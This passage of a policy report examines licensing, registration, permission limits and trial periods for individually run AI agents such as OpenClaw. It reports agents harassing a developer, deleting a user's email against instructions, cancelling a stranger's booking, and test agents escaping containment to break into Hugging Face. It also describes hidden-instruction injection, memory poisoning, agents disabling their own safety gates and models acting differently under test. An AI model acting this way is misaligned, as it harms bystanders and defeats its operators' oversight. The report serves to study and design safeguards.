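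| A cheap way to settle disputes | Often | Informally | No | Inside clubs |
| The state accepts the users' right to organise | Yes, with a formal agreement | Yes | Yes, but it made little difference | Yes |
| Local groups within larger ones | Clubs, ARRL, the FCC and international bodies | Local chapters, EAA and the FAA | A few clubs, then the FCC | Clubs, AMA and the FAA, with most owners outside the first two |

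Amateur radio meets nearly all the conditions. Bustamante and colleagues, who apply a similar list to the hobby, describe several layers of informal rules beneath the FCC's. Voluntary band plans suggest which frequencies to use for each purpose. Some regional groups, such as the New England Spectrum Management Council, have detailed procedures for dealing with interference. Self-appointed "frequency police", who are not always popular, scold strangers for breaches of etiquette.

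Homebuilt aircraft fit the theory less well, because builders don't share a resource that one of them can use up. But they all depend on the government's tolerance. A run of accidents involving people on the ground could bring stricter rules for everyone, which gives careful builders a reason to worry about careless ones.

The drone case is the most useful test of the conditions because AMA met so many of them. It had rules that suited the hobby, small penalties, local clubs and decades of official tolerance, but none of these extended beyond its members. Once people could fly without joining, the FAA could learn very little from the clubs' good order about how the average owner behaved. CB also lacked a clear line between members and outsiders from early in its boom.

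Size is another possible explanation, but the speed of growth may matter more. The largest group in Ostrom's main cases had about 15,000 people, while CB had 20 million sets. Yet amateur radio has kept reasonable order among more than 700,000 licensees, so a group that large can keep order. Experienced amateurs outnumber each year's newcomers many times over and can teach them the customs, whereas most CB users in 1976 had never known a well-run band.

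Ostrom's conditions also concern users who harm one another. They do much less to protect people outside the group, who have no vote on its rules and may not know that it exists. On the amateur bands, interference usually affects another amateur, who has a receiver and knows enough to complain. The farmer beside the airfield and the customer on the gym's waiting list are in a weaker position.

### Entry cost, identity and help from the state

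Amateur radio and homebuilding take time to enter, identify their participants and have the backing of a regulator. CB and early consumer drones were cheap to enter and hard to trace, and their regulators struggled to act. These three differences mostly occur together, and there are only four cases, so nobody can work out how much each difference contributed. CB users may also have been less willing to follow rules from the start, since some bought radios to avoid speeding tickets.

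The decline of the Official Observers comes closest to isolating the effect of one of the three, FCC enforcement. Amateurs still had to pass an exam and give a call sign throughout that period, but the FCC cut back its enforcement, and the volunteers largely stopped reporting. This is fairly good evidence that volunteers need the state to act on their reports. It is weaker evidence about how amateurs behaved on the air, because ARRL counted observers' reports rather than violations.

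Milder penalties seem to require knowing who members are, since nobody can send an advisory notice to an unknown nickname. But identification isn't enough to stop every offender, as Beaudet and Crowell both had licences and known addresses. Entry requirements don't stop such people either. They probably help by slowing growth and giving most members something they would hate to lose, though a $5 registration or a test that nobody fails does neither.

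The four cases therefore support only the claim that clubs can keep order among people who have invested something in belonging and can be identified, if the state deals with the few who refuse to listen. None of the cases shows a club governing large numbers of anonymous people who can start in an afternoon, as most people who run their own agents can.

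## Could agents or their operators be registered or licensed?

Clubs have little influence over anonymous people who can set up an agent in an afternoon, but a law could require those people to give their names first, or even to pass an exam. Proposals for agents often combine requirements with different purposes. One gives the agent an identity that others can recognise, another links that identity to a person, and an exam would check that the person is competent.

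### Identifying, registering and examining

Identification lets others recognise an agent they have dealt with before. A username is enough if nobody imitates it, but a digital signature is safer. The agent's software signs each request to a website with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. Anyone can read out another operator's call sign over the radio, but someone who knows only an agent's name can't produce its signature. A website can block an agent it recognises without knowing who runs it.

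Registration links an agent to a person who is accountable for it. Its value depends on how carefully someone checks that person's identity, since anyone can open a new email account in a minute. An exam is separate from registration and identity checks, and could in theory work even if agents carried no identity.

The agent MJ Rathbun had an identity but wasn't registered. Scott Shambaugh knew from the start which account had attacked him, and GitHub could have closed it, but he didn't know whom to complain to. Registration would have given him, or at least a court, the operator's name. An exam might have changed nothing, because the operator already knew to run the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts and would probably have scored well.

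### What individuals would have to do

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes registering agents so that someone identifiable is accountable for them. Similarly, a company that wants to do business in a US state usually has to register there and name someone who can receive legal papers. The equivalent for a hobbyist would be a form with a name and a working address, much like an amateur radio operator's entry in the FCC's database.

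Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School proposes three tiers, with a bond at the top. In a typical bond, a company called a surety promises to pay victims up to a fixed sum if the operator doesn't, and then recovers the money from the operator. The surety therefore has a reason to check the operator first. At 3% a year, a $10,000 bond would cost $300 annually, which could be as much as a light user spends on the model itself. But a bond helps when a victim finds the operator and the operator has no money, a problem that registration doesn't solve.

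*How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from the difficulty of telling which agent did something when agents can copy themselves, split up or run on several models at once. The paper separates "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human, from "thick" identification, which tells one agent from another over time. It proposes a new kind of registered company that humans would own and AI systems would run. The company could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, so a victim could take it to court without working out which copy of a program had caused the harm.

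A recent attack shows how hard it can be to count agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, cites an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and more than 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board. Registering each agent separately would have created hundreds of entries for one responsible company. For individuals, too, it makes more sense to register the person and list their agents under that entry.

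A proposal in Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are incorporated, would create a legal entity for agents. For a hobbyist, forming any company means fees, paperwork and usually an annual tax. Owners normally aren't liable for a company's debts, so an operator could put an agent into a company with no assets and leave anyone the agent harmed with nothing to collect. Delaware also lets people form an ordinary company without naming its owners in the public filing. A new entity would help victims only if the law required it to identify its owner and hold some money or insurance.

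### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The proposal with the most detail about individuals is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. Its main purpose is to promote competition. It would require any online platform with more than 50 million US customers to provide an interface through which a customer's chosen agent (a "custodial user agent" in the draft) could shop, post or change settings on the same terms as the customer.

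The provider of an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent used one of these interfaces. The definition of a provider includes "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf", so someone running OpenClaw at home would have to register like any company, although only to use the interfaces. The draft is less clear about a woman who also runs an agent for her husband. She would no longer be acting only for herself, so she would count as a provider only if an individual can be an "entity".

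Registering might take a few minutes, because the FTC could let providers self-attest, or declare that they meet the terms. But the FTC or an approved certification body would still have to evaluate each registration within 180 days. If 300,000 individuals registered at once, as many as registered drones in the first month of that scheme, and each registration took 15 minutes to evaluate, the work would take 75,000 hours, or about 70 people working full time for 180 days. A quick automated check is more likely, and it would catch mistakes on the form more often than lies.

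*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from the same office, explains that registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as tools for users. Its example is the quiz app that collected Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica. Self-attestation alone would be a weak defence against such an app, since its maker would lie. The FTC could punish the maker or remove the registration only after discovering the lie.

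Registration would also entitle hobbyists to fair and non-discriminatory terms from platforms, with any fees kept in proportion to the cost and risk of serving them. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to give reasons, allow time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days) and report the refusal to the FTC, which could overturn it. At present, if a large website blocks an individual's agent, that person has almost no way to appeal.

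The duties in the draft make less sense when the provider and the user are the same person. An agent must follow its user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user and keep records that the user can see, and nobody can waive these duties by contract or consent. When Summer Yue's agent deleted her email, it acted against her directions. If the draft had been law and had covered her email service, the FTC could in principle have removed her registration for letting her own agent harm her. The FTC would probably never do this, but the example shows that Warner's staff wrote the duties with companies and their customers in mind.

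People other than the agent's user get much less protection. Andrew Bird's agent, for example, was trying to help its user when it cancelled another person's place at the gym. The draft does require ordinary care, and it lets platforms shut out agents that repeatedly help with fraud or malicious activity. It would also set up a working group on harm that agents cause through fraud, misuse or honest mistakes, but the group would cover only harm to businesses and the government. An agent's user may also order it to delete its records, so an operator who expected a complaint could destroy the best evidence.

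The law would not cover many of the places where an agent can cause trouble, such as a gym's booking system, which has far fewer than 50 million customers. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also does not address agents that control a user's browser and act "as" the user, which is how many OpenClaw agents visit websites. The bill instead gives agents a separate way to access websites, so an operator who doesn't want to register could keep using the ordinary one unless the website detected the agent. The bill's definition of a custodial user agent covers only agents that act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". An agent that hides what it is may not meet that definition, and so may escape the duties as well as the registration.

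Even willing operators might struggle to comply. Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that there are not yet reliable ways to record what an agent did and why. An OpenClaw log can record that the agent deleted a message, but the model's explanation of its reasons may be wrong. A hobbyist could meet a duty to record an agent's actions, but even most companies could not meet a duty to prove its loyalty.

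### What happened to the bill

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, along with several other AI bills. The announcement, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), still promises an FTC registry for trusted agents. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

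It is uncertain whether the introduced bill still counts self-run agents, though it seems more likely than not. The bill has the same number of pages as the June draft and cites the same federal statutes, which suggests that Warner's staff changed little. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine read the bill as assuming that consumers will get their agents from third-party providers, and its analysis doesn't mention people who run their own. The firm may have passed over the two-line clause on self-run agents because it matters little to its corporate clients, or Warner's staff may have removed the clause.

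The bill does not appear to have moved since July. In *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, Belmore (2026) reports that a Senate objection stopped one of Warner's AI bills around the start of October. The phrase "AI safety bill" fits a companion bill on testing advanced models better than it fits the AI AGENT Act. Either way, a bill with one Democratic sponsor has poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Senate, so hobbyists are unlikely to have to register with the FTC soon.

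### Where somebody can refuse an agent

A registration rule needs enforcement points, places where somebody can check an agent and refuse it. The FCC has few of these for radio, which is one reason Philip Beaudet could play music over other people's conversations for years. An AI agent, by contrast, depends on other companies for almost everything it does, and some of them can cut it off in seconds.

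| Enforcement point | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The agent's instructions, the material it reads and the actions it requests | A single request or the whole account | Work sent to other providers, and models running on the operator's own hardware |
| Website | Everything the agent does on that site | Logins, posts and purchases | The operator's instructions, and often whether a visitor is an agent |
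| Payment service | The payer, the seller and the amount | A payment | Harm that involves no payment |
| Host | The customer's account and the server's traffic | The server itself | Agents on home computers, and usually what an agent is trying to do |
| Skill marketplace | Who uploaded a skill, and its code | A listing | Skills from elsewhere, and what a skill leads the model to do later |

Model providers see the most of an agent's activity, but MJ Rathbun's operator used several of them so that none could see all of it. A shared register could help providers combine what they know about one operator. It would also let companies learn a great deal about that person's private life, since what an agent sends to its model may include the operator's email, diary and bank balance.

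Websites are better placed to protect third parties, because most of the harm to strangers happens on them. The login company WorkOS describes one way for a website to tie an agent to a person. The agent gives its user's email address when it registers. The website creates a six-digit code, which the agent passes to the user, and the user confirms it on the website. Until then, the website withholds the agent's credential. A looser version gives the agent limited access immediately and full access once a user claims it. Both versions stop an agent from opening accounts that nobody knows about, but they verify only that someone controls an email account, not who that person is.

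Payment services usually know their customers' real names, because US law requires banks to check them. This makes payment services the best place to enforce rules on agents that spend money. But they could not have done anything about the article on Shambaugh, the cancelled gym place or the deleted inbox, because no payment caused those harms.

Hosts differ in how much control they have over the agents on their servers. A company that rents out plain servers may know little about what runs on them, while Operator sets up OpenClaw for its customers and manages the running software. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require customers to open an account and prohibit unlawful use, so the company has a reason and the means to stop an agent after a complaint. A customer could put the agent out of the company's reach by moving it to a home computer.

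Skill marketplaces can remove dangerous add-ons before thousands of people install them, and a register of skill authors might discourage someone from uploading the same malicious program under a hundred names. Marketplaces have much less information about the people who run agents, so they are a poor place to enforce an operator's licence.

A serious drawback of refusal by a company is that the company can act without a hearing. The FCC's case against William Crowell lasted years because he had a right to contest it, whereas a website can close an account by mistake and never reply to the owner. The notice and appeal rights in Warner's draft would be a reasonable compromise, but they would apply only to the largest platforms.

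### Open-weight models

An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no model provider that could ask for a registration number. This matters more because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

That gap is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. Bird's agent, which ran on a closed model, exploited the gym's booking system in April 2026. If open-weight models were six months behind, people could download a model of similar ability by October. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a registration rule for model providers would mostly delay access to each new level of ability. An operator can also retrain an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

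Hardware limits the problem for now, because the largest open-weight models generally need far more memory than a home computer has. Most people who want to use one must rent a powerful server or pay a company to run the model, and either business could check a register. The models that fit on a home computer are weaker, so hobbyists who use them are further behind the best models. But many harmful tasks don't need the best model, and even a small one can easily write a nasty article about a stranger.

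A law requiring a licence to run open-weight models would be very hard to enforce, since a model running in someone's spare room looks like any other program. It would also hurt people who have good reasons to use these models, such as keeping their medical letters off a company's servers. Websites and payment services are more reliable places to enforce rules because an agent has to deal with them whichever model it uses.

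### Anonymity, beginners and incumbents

Registration burdens people who have done nothing wrong, most seriously by taking away their anonymity. Amateur radio operators accept that anybody can look up their names, but a radio conversation reveals less about a person than an agent that reads their mail and publishes their opinions. A list of people whose agents hold passwords would also attract thieves. The register could keep names private and give each agent a public code, as the drone rules do, with a court deciding when a victim may learn the name. That would have been enough for Shambaugh, though going to court would take more time and money than looking up a call sign.

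US constitutional law might prevent a broad registration rule. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a village's requirement that people get a permit before promoting a cause door to door, partly because the permit ended their anonymity. An operator whose agent posts political opinions could make a similar argument. The Court accepted radio licensing in 1943 because frequencies were scarce, but the web has no such shortage. A rule limited to payments or special interfaces would be much easier to defend.

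The choice of registrar matters too. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) lets the President dismiss FTC commissioners, and suggests that the registration requirement may assume the agency is more independent than it is. An administration that disliked an activist's agent could find a reason not to register it. Having several independent registrars would reduce this risk if operators could choose among them.

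For beginners, the burden depends mainly on what triggers registration. A form and a small fee would deter few people who already pay for a model. Requiring registration before someone tries OpenClaw on a practice inbox would make little sense, since nobody else is at risk. A larger, less visible burden could come from platforms, because under Warner's draft each large platform may set its own security standards for agents. If one required an outside audit, which a company would pay for, a hobbyist would give up.

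Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, has argued that licensing AI protects incumbents. A company with a licence gains from making new ones harder to get, and it can afford the lawyers who help write the requirements. This objection is strong against a bond or a compulsory audit, which cost a large company almost nothing relative to its revenue, but weaker against a cheap licence with no limit on numbers. The FCC has granted amateur licences on those terms for decades without creating a powerful group of incumbents, although the ban on commercial use also means nobody stands to make much money by keeping others out.

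A lack of registration can also protect incumbents, because a platform may then ban other companies' agents and offer its own. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, presents the AI AGENT Act as a way for startups to compete on equal terms with the largest technology companies. Goodman mentions the closest precedent, the FCC's 1968 Carterfone decision, which forced telephone companies to let customers attach their own devices.

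After Carterfone, in the 1970s, the FCC began registering types of telephone equipment, so that a customer could plug in an approved telephone without registering personally. A regulator could similarly approve a standard version of OpenClaw with locked settings, so that beginners who used it unchanged wouldn't have to register. But somebody would have to apply for the approval and take responsibility for the result, which a volunteer project may not want to do. The approval would also mean much less once an operator unlocked the settings or added a stranger's skill.

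### Foreign operators and deliberate evaders

Radio and aviation handle foreign operators through treaties. The first characters of a call sign or aircraft registration show which country issued it, and countries recognise one another's licences under agreed conditions. Agents have no comparable system, and an operator abroad can reach an American website as easily as one in the United States. Websites can still apply the same check to operators in every country, although the FCC has no such control over transmitters abroad. Small websites that check nobody remain a problem, as does email, because a stranger's agent can write to any address it finds.

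People who plan to commit fraud with an agent won't register it honestly. They may use a stolen identity, pay someone else to register, or ignore the rule. Supporters of registration can reply that a register would still be useful without criminals on it. If nearly all honest agents carry a registration code, websites can refuse agents without one, much as amateur radio operators notice a station that never gives its call sign.

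That reply has a weakness, because everyone who transmits on the amateur bands needs a call sign, whereas most visitors to a website are people, who need no code. An unregistered agent can pretend to be a person using a browser, and its missing code then arouses no suspicion. To close this gap, websites would have to make visitors prove that they are human. Some already do so with puzzles, but capable models can often solve them. Stronger proofs, such as a passport-based credential, would take anonymity away from hundreds of millions of people to catch a much smaller number of agents.

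Registration would therefore work best on careless operators, who have no strong reason to hide and may account for much of the harm. Bird and Yue both used their own names, and MJ Rathbun's operator might have supervised the agent more closely if GitHub had known the operator's identity. Registration would do much less to stop someone who runs a hundred agents to harass people, though failing to register could be added to the charges if the police found them.

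### Would an exam predict safe operation?

A licensing exam is worth requiring only if it leads the people who pass to run agents more safely. An exam could cover permissions, hidden instructions and the stop command, but Yue's deleted inbox suggests that expertise in AI may not be enough to run an agent safely.

Aircraft records show that the homebuilt pilots who crashed mostly lacked practice in that type of aircraft, not flying experience in general. Similarly, the danger with agents may come from an operator's unfamiliarity with one program and its settings, which a general exam would mostly not test. A more specific exam would soon be out of date. Volunteers revise each amateur radio question pool every four years, but OpenClaw went from its first release to version 2.0 in about ten months.

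Candidates could also have their own agents take the test, a problem that radio examiners hardly had to consider. Current models can easily answer multiple-choice questions, so an unsupervised online exam would show almost nothing about what the candidate knows. Supervised exams are possible, but at the rate ARRL's volunteers worked in 2017, they would need 14 years to examine 500,000 agent operators once.

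Nobody has shown that such an exam would reduce harm, but researchers could test this in a trial. They could randomly assign new operators either to take a course and exam or to start without one, then compare serious incidents over six months. Random assignment would avoid the selection problem that makes the evidence on radio exams and flight advisors hard to interpret. If 2% of untrained operators had a serious incident and the course halved that rate, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A model provider or a government could afford such a trial, and it would cost much less than licensing everyone without evidence that licensing works.

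A practical test would probably predict more than a written one. An examiner could give the candidate's agent a dummy inbox containing a hidden instruction to forward a password, and see whether it obeyed. The examiner could then tell the candidate to stop the agent halfway through a task. The second exercise tests the operator, and Yue might have failed it. The first mostly tests the agent and its settings, so a pass would mean little once the operator changed the model or gave the agent access to something new.

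## What limits and trial periods could an agent be given?

A test of one agent means little once its operator changes the model, so a regulator could limit what agents may do, whoever runs them. Amateur radio rules limit transmitter power and frequency, and homebuilt aircraft rules limit where an untested aircraft may fly and whom it may carry. A useful limit has to restrict something measurable that tracks harm, as transmitter power does because a stronger signal disturbs more listeners. Software also has to be able to enforce the limit on its own, because an agent often runs while its operator is asleep.

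### What could play the part of transmitter power?

No single number does for an agent what watts do for a transmitter. Six possible limits each cover part of the danger:

| Limit on | Does it track harm? | Can anyone measure it? | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Only for losses of money | Yes, exactly | Yes, through a prepaid card or payment service |
| Actions per hour | Partly, since it limits how many failures occur but not how bad each one is | Yes, by counting messages or deletions | Yes |
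| Accounts the agent may write to | Well | Yes, as a list | Yes, if the company that hosts the account offers read-only access |
| Contact with strangers | Best of the six for harm to third parties | Roughly | Fairly well for email and chat, poorly on websites |
| Hours unattended | Weakly | Hours yes, attention no | Yes, with a timer |
| Installing skills and altering itself | Indirectly, by protecting the other limits | Yes, as changes to files | Only if the agent can't reach the controls |

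A prepaid card with $50 on it limits an agent's purchases to $50, and a cap on the model account limits how long a runaway agent can keep working. But none of the three well-known incidents involved a purchase, and an agent can write a nasty article for very little money.

Limiting how many actions an agent can take in a given period makes failures smaller. Chris Boyd's agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages, but with a cap of 20 a day it would have sent only 20 before the next morning. What the cap counts matters, because one command can delete a whole folder. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance from Singapore's communications and media regulator, recommends routing all of an agent's outgoing traffic through a proxy, a separate program that can limit the rate of traffic and block services that aren't on an approved list. Pirch and colleagues compared four agent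 systems and found that OpenClaw had no such filter, while NemoClaw, Nvidia's package for running OpenClaw inside a restricted environment, had one.

The list of accounts an agent may write to is the closest match to an amateur's frequency bands. An email company can enforce such a list by giving the agent a key that lets it read mail but not send or delete it. IMDA also advises giving the agent accounts of its own. That protects the operator more than anyone else, since the agent MJ Rathbun used its own accounts to attack Scott Shambaugh.

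Limiting an agent's contact with strangers does the most to protect people who never agreed to take part. OpenClaw already limits incoming contact. According to its *Security* page, most chat channels by default answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. Outgoing contact is harder to limit. Software can check an email's recipient against the operator's address book, but it can't tell from a click on a booking page whose reservation the click will cancel. So the operator would have to list the websites where the agent may submit anything.

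Unattended hours are a weaker basis for limits. The article about Shambaugh appeared eight hours into a 59-hour run, so a four-hour limit would have interrupted the agent first, but a twelve-hour limit would not have. Summer Yue was watching when her agent deleted her email, so a limit on unattended hours would not have applied. A timer is still worth having because it is easy to add and limits how long a failure can continue.

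Self-alteration matters because an agent that can change its own controls can remove every other limit. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe their own company's gate, which checks each command before it runs. They concede that an agent able to run commands on the same machine could edit the file that switches the gate on. IMDA recommends keeping kill switches and logs on a system the agent can't modify. A hobbyist could do this with a second computer or, less securely, a separate user account.

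### Levels of autonomy and existing permissions

Researchers have published several scales of agent autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user plans and the agent helps on request. At the next three levels, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is blocked or about to do something consequential. At the top level, the user is an observer whose only control is an off switch. *ASTELD*, by Li and colleagues, uses a different five-level scale and places OpenClaw as high as level 4, at which an agent breaks down and completes a complex goal by itself.

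Autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent with only a calculator, which may run unsupervised all day without harming anyone. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats what an agent may do separately from how independently it may do it. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) attaches trust to each skill, so a sales agent can assess potential customers freely but only draft contract terms. A home agent could similarly file receipts on its own but need approval for every email. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and not on who approved it. For example, a photograph deleted without a backup is lost even if a person approved the deletion.

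Current software supplies many of the parts for such limits. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* page lists five settings for running commands. OpenClaw can block them all, run only those on a list, ask a person about anything unlisted, let an automatic reviewer decide, or run everything. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* page describes a read-only session in which the software removes the tools for writing and editing files, so the model cannot call them. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has "deny" rules that apply even in the mode that skips approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* page.

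These systems protect the public less well than they protect the operator. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* page, commands run on the host computer without any approval unless the operator tightens the default settings. The settings also sort commands mainly by their danger to the computer, so they may not restrict actions that harm other people, such as uploading an insulting article.

### An illustrative ladder

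The following ladder illustrates one way to combine these parts. The 300 actions at step 3 and the three months at step 4 come from the calculation in the next part. The other numbers are guesses that a trial could improve.

| Step | Entry condition | Limits | What stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only | The agent runs on its own machine or user account, and the operator has practised stopping it | It may read listed accounts and websites and save drafts in its own folder | Its keys don't allow writing, and the operator can cancel them |
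| 2. Act with approval | Two weeks at step 1, and a dummy inbox test in which the agent ignores a hidden instruction | Every message, deletion, post or purchase waits for approval, with at most 20 requests a day | Silence counts as a refusal, and three refusals in a row pause the agent |
| 3. Act alone within caps | 300 approved actions of one kind without a serious failure | Only that kind of action, only in the operator's private accounts, only if the operator can undo it, and at most 200 a day | A counter, and a timer that halts the agent after four hours without contact |
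| 4. Act alone towards strangers or with money | Three months at step 3 without a serious failure, and a contact address on everything the agent sends | Listed websites, five new recipients a day and $50 a week. Posts about a named person still need approval | The payment cap, and a pause after any complaint until the operator responds |

Even in step 1, an agent that can read private email and open any web page can leak an email by putting its text in the address of a page it requests, so the list of permitted websites matters from the start.

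Step 2 depends on the operator reading the requests, and the evidence suggests that people often don't read them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and swapped a clearly dangerous command into one prompt partway through each session. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was justifying its decision to replace approvals with the checker, and the testers weren't risking their own files, so people may be more careful at home. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

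The same article reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to read a request when it is rare and describes something they care about. Step 2 therefore limits requests to 20 a day, and an operator would do better to approve one plan to archive last year's newsletters than 400 separate commands.

Somebody also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. OpenClaw normally blocks the command, but an operator who has turned approvals off has usually changed that fallback too.

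Moving up this ladder should be harder than moving down. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires evidence of competence and a recorded human decision for promotion, but makes demotion automatic when quality drops. Here, one serious failure at step 3 or 4 would send the kind of action involved back to step 2.

Some actions should never reach step 3, however good the agent's record. Taneja and Weber sort commands into 33 classes and permanently exclude 13 from unattended use, including reading stored passwords and deleting code repositories. IMDA is stricter about money and advises individuals not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw for financial transactions. A $50 weekly allowance goes against that advice, but it seems acceptable here because the operator would lose the money, whereas a stranger who complains never accepted any risk. Pranksters could abuse the complaint rule to halt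 other people's agents, but a hobbyist can usually tolerate a pause.

### What a clean trial proves

Completing 300 approved actions without a serious failure is limited evidence of an agent's reliability. Suppose each action has the same chance, p, of a serious failure, and that one action's result has no effect on the next. The chance of n clean actions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which for 300 actions is about 1 per cent. An agent with a higher failure rate would pass the trial less than one time in 20.

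Solving the equation gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is fairly large. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. For an agent that takes 200 actions a day, the results look like this:

| Clean actions in the trial | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at 200 actions a day |
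|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 52 a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five days |

After 300 clean actions, the agent's failure rate may well be far below the 1% bound, but the trial can't distinguish a nearly perfect agent from one that will fail twice a day. Taneja and Weber apply the calculation to the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

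A more intuitive version uses time. To show that serious failures happen no more than once a month, an agent must run for about three months at the same workload without a serious failure. The entry condition for step 4 is based on this figure. To show no more than one a year, the agent must run for three years without a serious failure, or about 219,000 actions at 200 a day. Few people would wait that long, and the model would be obsolete before the trial ended.

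Persistent operators can also pass by luck. If 10,000 people ran agents that failed 1% of the time, about 490 of the agents would complete 300 actions without a failure on the first attempt, and the others could start again after each failure. By the formula Taneja and Weber use, such an agent needs about 1,940 actions on average to complete 300 in a row. At 20 approvals a day, that takes a little over three months, during which the agent would fail about 19 times. A rule that counts all failures, including those before a restart, would be fairer to the public than one that counts only the latest run.

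By the same arithmetic, the hours flown in Phase I flight testing show very little about safety, because forty accident-free hours can't rule out an accident every 13 hours, whereas homebuilts actually had about one every 4,700. Phase I helps because the pilot deliberately flies at the edges of the aircraft's range, and an aeroplane that is stable at 60 knots and at 80 knots is very probably stable at 70. Emails don't differ along a scale like airspeed, so testing an agent on two of them doesn't support the same kind of inference about a third.

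### Why the real assurance is weaker

The calculation assumes that actions are independent, but an agent's actions are often closely related. If it archives 300 newsletters in one evening on one instruction, the operator has learned about only one decision. *Physical AI* treats a robot's run of 1,000 steps as a single trial for the same reason. A better count for step 3 would be 300 separate tasks on different days, which would take most people many months.

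The person who approves an agent's actions also distorts its record. Taneja and Weber point out that if a reviewer catches the bad requests, a clean record partly measures the reviewer, who no longer checks requests once the agent is promoted. Anthropic's experiment suggests the opposite problem, that the reviewer misses most bad requests, so some actions recorded as clean were failures nobody noticed. A hobbyist can't easily tell which is happening. Reading a random tenth of the approved actions a week later would help a little.

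A trial can become irrelevant when the agent's task changes. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction because her real inbox was so large. That fault was very unlikely to appear in her small practice inbox, however many actions the agent completed there without error. A trial should therefore include the hardest conditions the operator expects, such as a full-size copy of the inbox, an ambiguous request and a refusal from another person.

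An agent has no stable rate of failure against hostile inputs for a trial to measure. It may read 10,000 harmless emails and then receive one from an attacker who studied the same software and worded the email to deceive it. IMDA warns that an attacker can plant several innocent-looking instructions in an agent's memory at different times that are harmful only when combined. An agent could store some of these instructions during the trial and still finish with a perfect record.

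A clean trial can't bound an agent's later conduct if its behaviour can change once the trial is over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves this for a broad class of tests. Even without a secret plan, a model may behave more cautiously when an inbox full of invented names looks like a test. Real email with the actions held back gives fewer clues than a dummy inbox, but it is more important to keep the caps and spot checks after promotion, so that the operator never relies on the trial alone.

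### When does a change restart the trial?

A major change, such as a different type of propeller, sends a homebuilt aircraft back to Phase I. Feng and colleagues propose something similar for agents. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and the certificate would lapse if the developer changed the model, prompts, tools or environment. Renewal could be quicker for a minor update.

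A new model should count as a major change. The same skill can lead to different actions with a different model, so a record earned with the old model is weak evidence of how its replacement will behave. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, automatically lowers an agent's level if an upgrade pushes its measured results past a set threshold. OpenClaw already lets operators set a separate ceiling for each model's commands, so an operator could let a tested model act alone and require any other model to ask first.

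A change to an agent's permissions should count as major if it lets the agent reach more people, accounts or money, and minor if it only removes access. New skills are harder to classify because even a small one can affect everything else the agent does. According to Pirch and colleagues, all four systems they studied put the output of every tool into the same text that the model reads. Hostile text from a skill that only reads the weather forecast could therefore influence what the agent does with email. The operator could limit this risk by giving the weather skill to a separate agent, as IMDA's advice to use several narrow agents would suggest.

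Software updates make strict retesting impractical. IMDA counted more than 100 OpenClaw releases by 27 April 2026, or about two every three days since the project began. If each one restarted a trial of at least 15 days, no agent would leave step 2. Operators would also put off security fixes, which IMDA advises them to install promptly. But *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists updates among the ways that hostile code can enter an agent, so exempting them all would be careless. A reasonable compromise is to install security fixes at once, run a short automatic set of test tasks, and drop the agent to step 2 if it fails any of them.

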